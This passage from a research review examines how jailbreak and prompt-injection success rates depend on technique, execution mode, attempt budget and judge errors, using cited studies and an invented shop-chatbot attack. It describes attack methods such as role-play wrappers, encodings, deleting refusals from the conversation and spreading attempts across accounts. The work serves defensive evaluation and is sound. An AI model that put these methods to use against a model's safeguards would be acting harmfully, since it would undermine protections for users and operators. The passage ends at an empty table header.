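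Some of that difference may reflect tuning. The existing methods in this experiment used settings that other researchers had chosen, while the agents could adjust their own methods' settings for the target. To account for this, a second experiment gave 25 existing methods 100 rounds of automatic tuning each. The best of these succeeded in 82% of prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist them, and the best agent-designed method succeeded in 100%. The agents had developed that method on other models and for a different task.

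The fixed budget covers only running each finished algorithm. It excludes the agents' design work, about 100 experiments per run, and the years of human research behind the existing methods. That research made a large difference on one optimisation task, where Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error to 0.12 with access to the full library but only to 2.12 when starting from GCG alone. Most of the model's progress came from combining and tuning published ideas.

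*Claudini* also compares one optimised attack with another, since the agents designed algorithms and did not choose the individual attack texts. It shows that agentic discovery can improve an optimised attack, but not how either attack would compare with one by a person or a simple script.

Three other experiments change how an attacker uses feedback. *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), gave the same attacking model the same number of queries in two conditions. In one, the model wrote independent attempts, and in the other, it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. The model succeeded more often when it saw the results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. This is good evidence that feedback helps when the number of queries is fixed, but the model could use any technique in either condition, so part of the benefit may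 have come from discovering a better one.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) restricts the attacker to a list of known jailbreaks. It compares a scripted attacker, which picks from the list at random, with an optimised attacker, which uses a bandit algorithm to favour jailbreaks that have worked while still trying others. The optimised attacker did consistently better, including when both could make several passes. Neither attacker wrote new text, so the improvement came entirely from better selection. But better selection means using some techniques more than others, so a comparison within a single technique would remove much of the benefit.

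Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG needs its gradients. They replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens but still tested the candidates and kept the best, as in the original algorithm. The random version succeeded in about 33% of cases on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with about 25% for the original. Both versions used the same technique and were optimised, so this is a comparison within one mode. The result suggests that GCG's success comes mostly from testing and selecting candidates.

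Their main comparison is less informative about execution. TAP succeeded in 44.6% of cases on the same model when it could tailor the attack to the user's task, and GCG succeeded in 23.0%. TAP's successful texts typically claimed authority or imitated a system notice, while GCG surrounded a plain instruction with meaningless tokens. Technique and search method changed together, so either could explain the 21.6-point difference.

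### Changing the techniques within one system

If execution predicts success better than technique does, changing an automated attacker's techniques should make relatively little difference to its success rate. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough test. In its system, one agent reads research papers and adds attacks to a library, and another selects and combines attacks from the library using a record of what has worked. The library started with four attacks designed by people, and the first agent added eight more.

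The researchers ran the system on Llama-3.1-70B with different libraries. They also report results for some of the human-designed attacks used alone.

| Attack on Llama-3.1-70B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ArtPrompt, an encoding that draws words as pictures made of characters | 32% |
| PAIR | 60% |
| A jailbreak written by an expert, known as Pliny | 63% |
| AutoRedTeamer with human-designed attacks only | 75% |
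| AutoRedTeamer with agent-proposed attacks only | 78% |
| AutoRedTeamer with both | 82% |

Changing the library moved the result by at most seven points, although the paper's text gives 86% for the full library, which would make the largest change 11 points. But using the human-designed attacks through the agent produced a result 12 points above the best listed attack on its own. This fits the idea that execution matters more than technique.

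This support is limited. The benchmark contains 240 requests, so each figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, and 75% and 78% are indistinguishable. The libraries were also all fairly good. A library containing only ArtPrompt would probably have done worse, since the three single attacks differ by as much as 31 points. The agent could also combine several attacks on the same request, producing techniques that none of the single attacks used. One item in the library, PAIR, is itself a search method.

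Results from Dreadnode's own software suggest that technique can greatly affect success when attacks are automated. Dheekonda and colleagues report an assessment of Llama Scout, a Meta model, in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time with a role-play wrapper, 80% with no transform and 75% in Base64. This 25-point spread is slightly larger than the gap between automated and manual attacks in Crucible. The assessment did not test every transform with the same attacks and goals, so this comparison also has confounders.

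In a more careful experiment, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the components of a multi-turn attack separately. It started with Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, and replaced one component at a time with its equivalent from another attack, keeping the budget, targets and judges the same. Replacing the component that writes the prompts reduced success substantially. Replacing the components that repair failed prompts, or decide when to retry and start again, had more moderate effects.

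Repair and retrying are part of execution. Prompt writing is harder to classify because it determines the technique but, in Crescendo, also depends on the conversation so far. Because of this ambiguity, the experiment does not show that technique matters more than execution. But it is evidence against the general claim that execution is the better predictor, since the parts that are clearly execution did not matter most.

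### Main effects and interactions

The *main effect* of execution is the difference in success between execution modes, averaged over several techniques. *Claudini* tests a single type of attack, so it cannot measure this effect or an interaction between execution and technique. It shows only that execution made a difference for that type.

*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) varied how three multi-turn attacks were executed, comparing existing implementations with versions run by an agent. In the agent-run versions, the prompts still came from each attack's own method, but the agent decided whether to continue, try another branch or return to an earlier point in the conversation. All the attacks targeted Llama-3.1-8B with the same 200 harmful requests, up to seven turns and up to three retries per turn.

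| Attack | Existing implementation | Run by the agent | Gain in points | Run by the agent, target has tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 65.0% | 76.0% | 11.0 | 55.5% |
| ActorAttack | 46.5% | 51.0% | 4.5 | 56.0% |
| Crescendo | 87.5% | 91.0% | 3.5 | 78.0% |

The agent improved all three attacks, by an average of 6.3 points. This is the closest result in these studies to a main effect of execution, but it is uncertain. For Crescendo, only the agent succeeded on 22 requests and only the existing implementation succeeded on 15, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The evidence is stronger for X-Teaming, where the corresponding counts were 47 and 25.

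Much of the X-Teaming improvement seems to come from the agent's ability to delete a failed attempt, including the target's refusal, from the conversation. The agent did this at least once in 36 of the 47 cases that only it solved. An attacker who can resend an edited conversation through a programming interface can do the same, but someone typing into the shop's chatbot may not be able to. Part of the apparent effect of execution is therefore due to the attacker's access to the target.

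With 200 requests per attack, the differences between the improvements of 11.0, 4.5 and 3.5 points are too small to establish that the effect of execution depends on technique. Crescendo also had little room to improve.

The last column shows a much clearer interaction, but it is between the attack and the target's environment, not execution mode. Dou and Yang gave the target tools and kept the attacker the same. Success fell by 13.0 points for Crescendo and 20.5 for X-Teaming, and rose by 5.0 for ActorAttack. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on, whereas ActorAttack establishes its roles early and tools can make the scenario feel more concrete. The rise for ActorAttack is the least certain of these changes, since the attack gained 42 successful requests and lost 32.

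Hofer and colleagues found a strong interaction within a single search method, TAP. They varied only the attacking model, using GPT-5-mini and the more capable GPT-5.

| Attack on Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini attacks | GPT-5 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to one task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| One text for many tasks | 10.7% | 45.2% |

The stronger attacker added 8.0 points when it knew the user's task and 34.5 when it had to write a single text for many tasks. All four cells have the same execution mode, yet the 34.5-point difference is considerably larger than the gap in Crucible. The label "optimised" is evidently too broad to predict success without also describing the model that does the search.

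The effect of a search method also depends on the budget and the target. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, each given the same number of calls to the target. One of them, Best-of-N, is scripted because it makes random changes to a prompt and ignores the replies. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%). With 100 calls, TAP did better against GPT-4o (85.0% to 54.5%), while Best-of-N did better against one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models (71.0% to 22.5%).

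These reversals mean that an optimised attack does not always beat a scripted one. They do not establish that technique and execution interact, because Best-of-N and TAP produce different kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues also found that a smaller budget hurt some attacks far more than others. On Llama-3-70B, ActorBreaker lost 35.9 points and Crescendo lost none.

Taken together, the controlled studies are evidence that feedback and better search increase attack success, at least for the attacks and targets they tested. The benefit varied with the budget, the target and the attacking model. Whether it also varies with the technique is still largely untested.

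### An experiment that would separate them

A factorial experiment would answer the question by testing every combination of technique, mode and budget. It might use four techniques: claimed authority, a fictional scenario, an encoding, and a demand that the reply begin a certain way. Testing each in all four modes, with limits of 1, 10 and 100 attempts, would require 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 cells.

The researchers would assign participants to cells at random, so that skilled or determined people did not all end up in the automated ones. This matters most in manual mode because human attackers range from experts to beginners, as Nasr and colleagues point out. Everyone would start with the same description and examples of the technique. A separate program would check each new text before it reached the target and send back any that used a different technique. Checking afterwards would be worse because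 the researchers might discard successful attacks from some modes more often than from others.

The single-attempt condition is a useful control because the attacker has no earlier replies to learn from, so any difference between modes must come from the quality of the first text. If the scripted and optimised attackers draw from the same examples, they should do equally well on that attempt. A difference that appears only at 10 or 100 attempts would then be evidence that feedback matters.

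The researchers could use the first 10 attempts of a 100-attempt run to measure a script's success at 10 attempts. For people or agents, they should do separate runs for each attempt limit, because an attacker who knows that only 10 attempts are available may skip cautious early probing.

The experiment should record time, money and attacker calls as well as target calls, including any work done before the first attempt. He and colleagues found that ReNeLLM, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests, needed only 3.9 target calls on average but many calls to the attacking model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows how spending can differ when technique is the same. It estimates the cost for two attackers of finding a reliable jailbreak in the same pool. One screens each candidate cheaply before testing it in full, and the other runs the full test every time.

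Every cell should use the same goals. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a composed attack achieved some goals on nearly every attempt and a long tail of others only rarely. If one mode received more of the easy goals, it would look more effective than it is. A single judge, blind to the mode, should assess all the replies. The attackers should get feedback from a different judge so that they cannot learn to exploit the one that decides the result.

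If *p* is the probability of success in a run, the analysis could fit this model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + technique + mode + budget + technique × mode + technique × budget + mode × budget + technique × mode × budget + goal

The "mode" term measures the main effect of execution. The "technique × mode" term measures whether that effect depends on the technique, and "mode × budget" measures whether it depends on the number of attempts. The claim by Mulla and colleagues would be supported if mode explained more of the variation in success than technique did at the same budget. If the "technique × mode" term were large, neither label would predict success well without the other.

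Human labour would be the main expense. With 50 goals per cell, the manual part of the experiment could require 22,200 messages, or 370 hours at one minute each. Even then, interactions between technique and mode would be hard to measure. If the runs were independent, the difference between two modes at one budget, averaged over the techniques, would have a margin of error of up to 10 points. The margin could reach 28 points for an interaction, which is the difference between two techniques in how much they benefit from a change of mode. Detecting an interaction as small as the one Dou and Yang's results suggest could take more than 1,000 goals per cell, although using the same goals throughout would reduce that number.

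Holding an agent to a single technique makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the freedom to change technique that partly defines agentic mode. A second group of agents should therefore choose techniques freely within the same budgets. The difference between the two groups would measure how much of an agent's advantage comes from changing technique, and how much remains when the agent can only search for better versions of one technique.

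## Effects on attack success rates and risk estimates

A full set of results from that experiment would contain one success rate for every combination of technique, execution mode and budget:

*s*(*t*, *m*, *b*) = the probability that an attacker who uses technique *t* in mode *m* with budget *b* meets the goal

The target, the attacker's access and the range of goals stay fixed. To estimate harm, a company also needs the frequency *f*, which is how many times a year someone mounts that kind of attack, and the severity *h*, which is the average harm when it succeeds. Summed over every combination,

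expected harm per year = Σ *f*(*t*, *m*, *b*) × *s*(*t*, *m*, *b*) × *h*(*t*, *m*, *b*)

A published success rate is a different sum:

reported rate = Σ *w*(*t*, *m*, *b*) × *s*(*t*, *m*, *b*)

Here *w* is the share of the tester's trials that went to each combination. Severity no longer appears, and the tester's choice of trials has replaced the frequency of real attacks.

Invented figures for the shop's chatbot show how much this can matter. Each attempt at the auditor story has a 1% chance of producing a customer's address. People type the story on 1,000 occasions a year, each time stopping after one address or four attempts. Ten people a year run the overnight program, which makes 300 attempts and keeps every address it gets.

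| | Typed attack | Overnight attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one address | 3.9% | 95.1% |
| Addresses per successful attack | 1 | 3.2 |
| Addresses exposed per year | 39 | 30 |

A red team that ran 100 attacks of each kind would report an overall success rate of about 50%, but the rate among the shop's actual attackers is about 5%. The typed attack exposes more customers despite its low success rate because many more people try it. If someone posted the program online and 100 people a year ran it, it would expose about 300 addresses, with no change in either attack's success rate.

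The real frequency of attacks is hard to measure because an operator can count only the attacks it notices. Some developers grade severity instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on safety and capability tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists four properties of a serious jailbreak: how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how little human effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Effort and ease of discovery affect frequency in the formula, while the other two properties mostly affect severity.

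Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting compliance, severity, cost and sensitivity to settings separately, because a single combined score hides what each contributes. This is good advice for benchmark designers, who can't know how often each attack occurs. But a company deciding which defence to pay for still has to combine the four measures.

### Many attempts at one goal

The attempt budget has the simplest effect on success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01, that chance is about 8% for eight attempts and 99% for 472. In Crucible, manual attackers averaged roughly eight attempts and automated attackers roughly 472, so budget alone could produce a gap of 91 percentage points between two groups whose individual attempts were equally good.

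This calculation uses the same *p* for every goal. If instead half the goals are impossible and the other half have *p* = 0.02, the average is still 0.01, but the success rate after 472 attempts is only about 50%, because no number of attempts helps with the impossible half.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) replaces the two groups with a continuous range. The success probability is unknown and follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β), where B is the Beta function. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the parameters become α + *k* and β + *n* − *k*, so the estimate improves as results come in. The last row of the table uses α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which describe a set of goals where most are nearly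 impossible and a few are easy.

| Goals | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 472 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have *p* = 0.01 | 1% | 7.7% | 99.1% |
| Half have *p* = 0, half *p* = 0.02 | 1% | 7.5% | 50.0% |
| Beta distribution with mean 0.01 | 1% | 5.9% | 32.5% |

Attack success rates look the same across the three sets of goals after one attempt and nearly the same after eight, so a tester can't tell from a short test which set a persistent attacker will face.

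When goals differ in difficulty and attempts are independent, extrapolating from the average always overestimates the success rate, because some of the extra attempts go to easy goals that earlier attempts already achieved. But if an attacker improves with each refusal, *p* rises during the attack, and the formula can underestimate the success rate.

Published prompt injection tests of Anthropic's models show the shortfall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card, which tested it operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Anthropic's September system card gives figures for Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts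 at each scenario. The predictions below apply the simple formula to the average.

| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts but far too high at 100 and 200, as would be expected if some scenarios were very hard and others easy. In the Opus 5 test, the attacker succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios and failed in all 200 attempts at each of the other 13.

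Repetition could also explain part of the shortfall, since sending nearly the same text 200 times doesn't amount to 200 independent attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that repeated attempts differ only if there is randomness in the attack text or in the target and its defences. As a quick check, it suggests dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

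*Depth, Not Breadth* also estimates success at smaller budgets without assuming a common *p*. If *k* of *M* saved attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that *N* of them, picked at random, include a success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in 100 attempts, ten attempts would include at least one about 19% of the time. Averaging this over the goals gives a curve for every budget up to 100. It says nothing about budgets beyond that, and it doesn't suit an attacker who learns, because the order of the attempts then matters.

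### One sample against 392

Some published comparisons of attack success rates depend on unequal numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues proposed an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B-Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

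For each request, they sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps but sampled only one reply to the final suffix. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 samples 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, using the suffixes it produced during the search.

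To test whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, they then sampled 49 replies to each request under each setting. On Llama 2 13B-Chat, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but raised others from almost zero to a small positive chance. The average barely changed, but small chances add up over repeated samples. The table of invented goals shows the same effect, which here appears in a real model.

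In a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they tried each unmodified request, the baseline, only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline's success rate was 0.31 and the best jailbreak's was 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, the success rate was 0.83.

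The best jailbreak appears to add 57 points over the one-attempt baseline, but it adds only five over the 50-attempt baseline. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on this model. Much of the apparent effect of technique was therefore an effect of budget, since a plain request sent 50 times is a scripted attack with almost no technique. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different judges. Very random sampling settings also produce more incoherent text, which some judges misclassify as compliance.

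Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. Each rate estimates an underlying probability. One condition, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the two probabilities would support the claim if researchers knew them exactly. Comparing the best of 392 replies with a single reply fails this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

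The other condition is *measurement validity*, which requires each rate to be a good measurement of its underlying probability. Either the requests or the judge can make a rate fail this condition. Chu and colleagues' set included ten requests about political activities, and they reported success rates above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten with OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was clearly allowed.

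Conceptual coherence in a comparison of two techniques means holding execution mode and budget fixed, or else stating that the claim is about whole attacks. It also means stating how many versions of the attack counted toward the success rate. Suppose three versions of the auditor story each work against a different four of twelve chatbots. The best single version succeeds against a third of the chatbots, but an attacker who sends all three succeeds against all twelve. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting this gap between the best version and all versions combined.

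It also addresses the main objection, that the best rate is the right one to report because it represents what an attacker can do. It accepts that the best rate is useful, but argues that this rate doesn't show whether an attack works in most versions or only after a long search. The difference matters most for manual attackers, who may stop before they find the one version that works.

### Judge errors

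A judge can mark a harmless reply as a success or miss a harmful one. If α is now the true chance that a reply is harmful, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate for one reply per goal as

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it marks the same way.

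In their example, two models give harmful replies exactly half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured rates can still be 60% for one model and 46% for the other, for instance if TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 for the first and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the same judge scores both models with equal accuracy.

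Judges' errors can differ by attack technique. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that meaningless suffixes may produce more confused replies, which judges tend to count as successful attacks. A higher success rate for suffixes than for role-play could then partly reflect the judge's errors.

A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate much more when attacks are repeated. If a model never gives a harmful reply, but a judge wrongly counts 1% of its replies as harmful, and these errors are independent, the measured success rate is 1% with one reply per goal, 63% with 100 and 98% with 392. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models repeated jailbreak attempts mathematically, includes the judge's false positive rate as a separate term for each reply.

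Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each and found that their three judges' results diverged widely. With only one reply per request, none of the judges had recorded a success.

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 replies |
|---|---|
| Checks only for stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3, scoring how specific and convincing the reply is | 50% |
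| One of the authors, reading informally | About 42% |

Some of the accepted replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. But even the lowest figure is far above zero, which suggests that repeating a request can get real help from a model that refuses the first time. The 42% is only a rough estimate because the manual reading had no written criteria.

Rechecking apparent successes removes many false positives. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used automated attacks to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Rechecking can't recover harmful replies that the original judge missed, so the corrected rate may be somewhat too low.

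### Success by attempts and by effort

VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how the success rate of prompt injection rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results.

Anthropic's September card reports attack success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 injection attacks. Gray Swan selected the attacks from public competitions like those that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe.

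| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The table shows that an attacker who succeeds 0.4% of the time in one attempt succeeds twelve times as often when given 15. But 15 attempts is still a short test. These low rates grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so the figures give little indication of where they would level off.

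The tests with 200 attempts are more informative, especially because Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. These measures can give very different impressions of a safeguard. When Gray Swan ran a stronger version of Shade against Opus 5 in the coding scenarios, 90.93% of attempts succeeded. Probes that inspect incoming data for injected instructions reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The probes would greatly reduce the harm from an attacker who has one chance, but would do little to stop one who can make 200 attempts unnoticed.

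The stronger attacker also changed the ranking of the models. Both versions of Shade made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning turned on and without the probes:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
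| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

With the stronger attacker, Opus 5 went from the second-lowest attack success rate to the highest. Gray Swan had trained that attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, so the attacker's techniques may have changed along with its skill. Both attackers count as optimised and had the same number of attempts, so even correct labels for mode and budget would not have been enough to predict the reversal.

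The ranking also compares products more than models, because a separate safety classifier sent many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, the classifier redirected about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic also notes that both attackers had trained on the test scenarios, an advantage that real attackers would usually lack.

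The number of attempts is only one measure of effort. According to the card, testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for known software vulnerabilities. They obtained none from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got an exploit with help from a weaker model, after a good deal of manual work. Reporting only a success rate of zero would have left out both the time and the weaker model's help.

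A second company, 10a Labs, sent "over 6,700 automated and manual prompts" and could not obtain anything usable as a weapon. This published total merges the two execution modes. Merging them doesn't distort the success rate here, because neither mode succeeded. But a reader can't tell how many of the prompts people wrote, so it is unclear how thoroughly each kind of attacker tested the model.

Even a large number of failed attempts is evidence only about similar attackers. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, no successes in 6,000 implies with 95% confidence that *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below about 0.05%. This bound does not apply to a different technique or a better search, which has its own *p*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wrote that a system's having withstood 6,000 attempts is no guarantee against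 someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### Reversals

Changing how an attacker executes two techniques can reverse which one succeeds more often. Nguyen and colleagues showed this on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, by comparing DeepInception, a fictional-scenario template, with an attack that repeatedly rewords the request.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 32% (one reply) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
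| Revised test | 66% (five replies) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. The revised test set the same maximum number of replies for both attacks, but it also cut rewriting's starting points from five to one, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole change. Each figure comes from 50 requests, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment. Even so, someone who recorded only the techniques, "fictional scenario" and "rewording", would have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which test they read.

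Pooling can produce a reversal even when every individual measurement is correct. In this invented log, technique A does better than technique B in both modes:

| | Manual | Optimised | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 180 of 900 (20%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |
| Technique B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |

Technique A's success rate is 10 points higher than B's in each mode but 38 points lower in the pooled results, an example of Simpson's paradox. Most of A's trials were manual and most of B's were optimised, so the pooled gap largely reflects the difference between modes. If both techniques had equal numbers of manual and optimised trials, A would succeed 50% of the time and B 40%.

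Which column to use depends on the question. If the log contains every attack on a real product, B caused more of the breaches, 640 out of 900, and would continue to do so if attackers kept their habits. But the pooled column does not correctly measure how well the model resists each technique. It could also lead a defender to concentrate on B, after which attackers with optimisers could switch to A and succeed more often than before.

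When the effect of mode is the same for both techniques, the size of the distortion is easy to calculate:

pooled lead of B = effect of mode × (optimised share of B − optimised share of A) − lead of A within each mode

In the example, that is 60 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 10 = 38 points. A much smaller imbalance would still cause a reversal, since with these effects B leads once its optimised share exceeds A's by 17 percentage points.

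Published evidence shows that unequal budgets, judges and attacker strength can distort attack success rates. Pooling modes could by itself reverse a comparison between techniques, but the public data can't confirm that this happens. Crucible is the obvious place to look, but Mulla and colleagues did not publish its success rates by technique and mode together. Their other figures limit how large the effect could be, since only about 5% of person-challenge pairings involved any automation. If people automated one technique in 15% of pairings and another in none, the overall 22-point gap in success rates between automated and manual attacks would shift the pooled comparison by about three points. The 37-point gap for usually manual techniques would shift it by about six. Shifts of this size could reorder two techniques only if their success rates were already close.

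Automated attackers made about three quarters of all the attempts in Crucible, so a technique's success rate per attempt could depend mainly on whether a few people had run long automated attacks with it.

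## Effects on how defences are tested and chosen

The shop could train the model to resist false pretexts, which would weaken the technique. It could also limit the number of messages per customer, which would hinder the overnight program but not the man who needed only four attempts. If it let the chatbot look up an address only after the customer had logged in, neither attacker would get one, even with a convincing story.

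### What each kind of defence can stop

Defences against techniques change how a model, or a filter in front of it, handles certain kinds of text. Damianakis and Psounis pair each of their six classes with defences that target it. The pairings follow from how the classes work, not from test results.

| Class of technique | Defences aimed at it |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Detecting that the model has drifted from its task; training it to rank instructions by source |
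| Structural spoofing | Marking or separating trusted and untrusted text |
| Obfuscation | Decoding text before checking it; filtering out encoded or improbable text |
| Social engineering | Training against persuasion; checking authority outside the conversation |
| Scenario framing | Training the model to behave the same way inside a fiction; limiting personas |
| Output coercion | Checking replies with a classifier; limiting who can dictate how a reply begins |

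Training shows a model many attacks with the right responses, so that it learns to resist similar texts. It gives much less protection against texts unlike any of the examples. A defence against one class of attack can also fail against another. Damianakis and Psounis point out that forged chat markers in a tool's output can override the ranking of sources that a model has learned.

Text normalisation converts a message to plain text before anything checks it, for instance by decoding Base64 or removing invisible characters. It can undo only the disguises its designers anticipated. AutoRISE's agent used examples to teach its targets a new cipher, which a standard decoder would probably miss. The auditor story is already in plain English, so normalisation would not change it.

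Other defences act on execution. An operator can limit the number of messages per account, suspend accounts that send suspicious ones, and look for signs of probing, such as hundreds of near-identical messages. These measures make repetition harder, which hinders scripts and search programs most, but they don't make any single message less persuasive.

Attackers can get round such measures by spreading their attempts across accounts. If the shop allowed four messages a night from each account, the overnight program would need 75 accounts to send all 300. Whether that stops anyone depends on how hard it is to open an account. Limits also do nothing about a suffix optimised on an open model, and a tight limit annoys customers with a lot of questions.

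An operator can also give the attacker less information. When Nasr and colleagues attacked programs that detect injections, their search program received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. Withholding the score would slow the search, unless the attacker can run a copy of the detector.

Restrictions on untrusted data act on the channel. In the system designs that Damianakis and Psounis describe, software outside the model controls which actions an agent can take and where data can go, regardless of what the model outputs. A malicious email might still cause the model to try to forward a private file, but the software would block it. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the technique or on how many versions of the email the attacker tried.

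The guarantee covers only actions and data flows. The model still confuses instructions with data, so a web page could bias the summary a user asked for. Damianakis and Psounis report that practitioners work on the assumption that no model behaviour makes an agent safe once it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any of the three makes the agent less useful. Filtering outside data also does not help when the user is the attacker, as in both attacks on the shop, where the equivalent restriction is the login.

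The choice of defence can depend on how attacks are executed. The invented figures for the shop are 1,000 typed attacks and ten overnight ones a year. Suppose the shop must choose between a limit of four messages per person and extra training that halves the chance that an attempt works.

| | Addresses exposed per year, 10 people run the program | Addresses exposed per year, 100 people run it |
|---|---|---|
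| No new defence | 69 | 339 |
| Limit of four messages | 40 | 43 |
| Training that halves success | 35 | 170 |

If ten people run the program, training is slightly better than the limit because it also protects against the typed attacks, but if 100 people run it, the limit is far better. The calculation assumes that nobody opens extra accounts or improves the story. Even so, a shop that had logged every attack as "false pretext" couldn't tell which column it was in and could easily choose the wrong defence.

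### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers often test a defence on a static attack set, which is a fixed collection of known attacks. Others run a published search program, such as GCG, without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that both tests are too weak, and that a convincing test needs an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence and has plenty of computing power. By their standard, a test that uses an optimised attack is not necessarily adaptive.

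They tested this argument on twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their attacks came from four families: gradient search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

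| Defence | How it works | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
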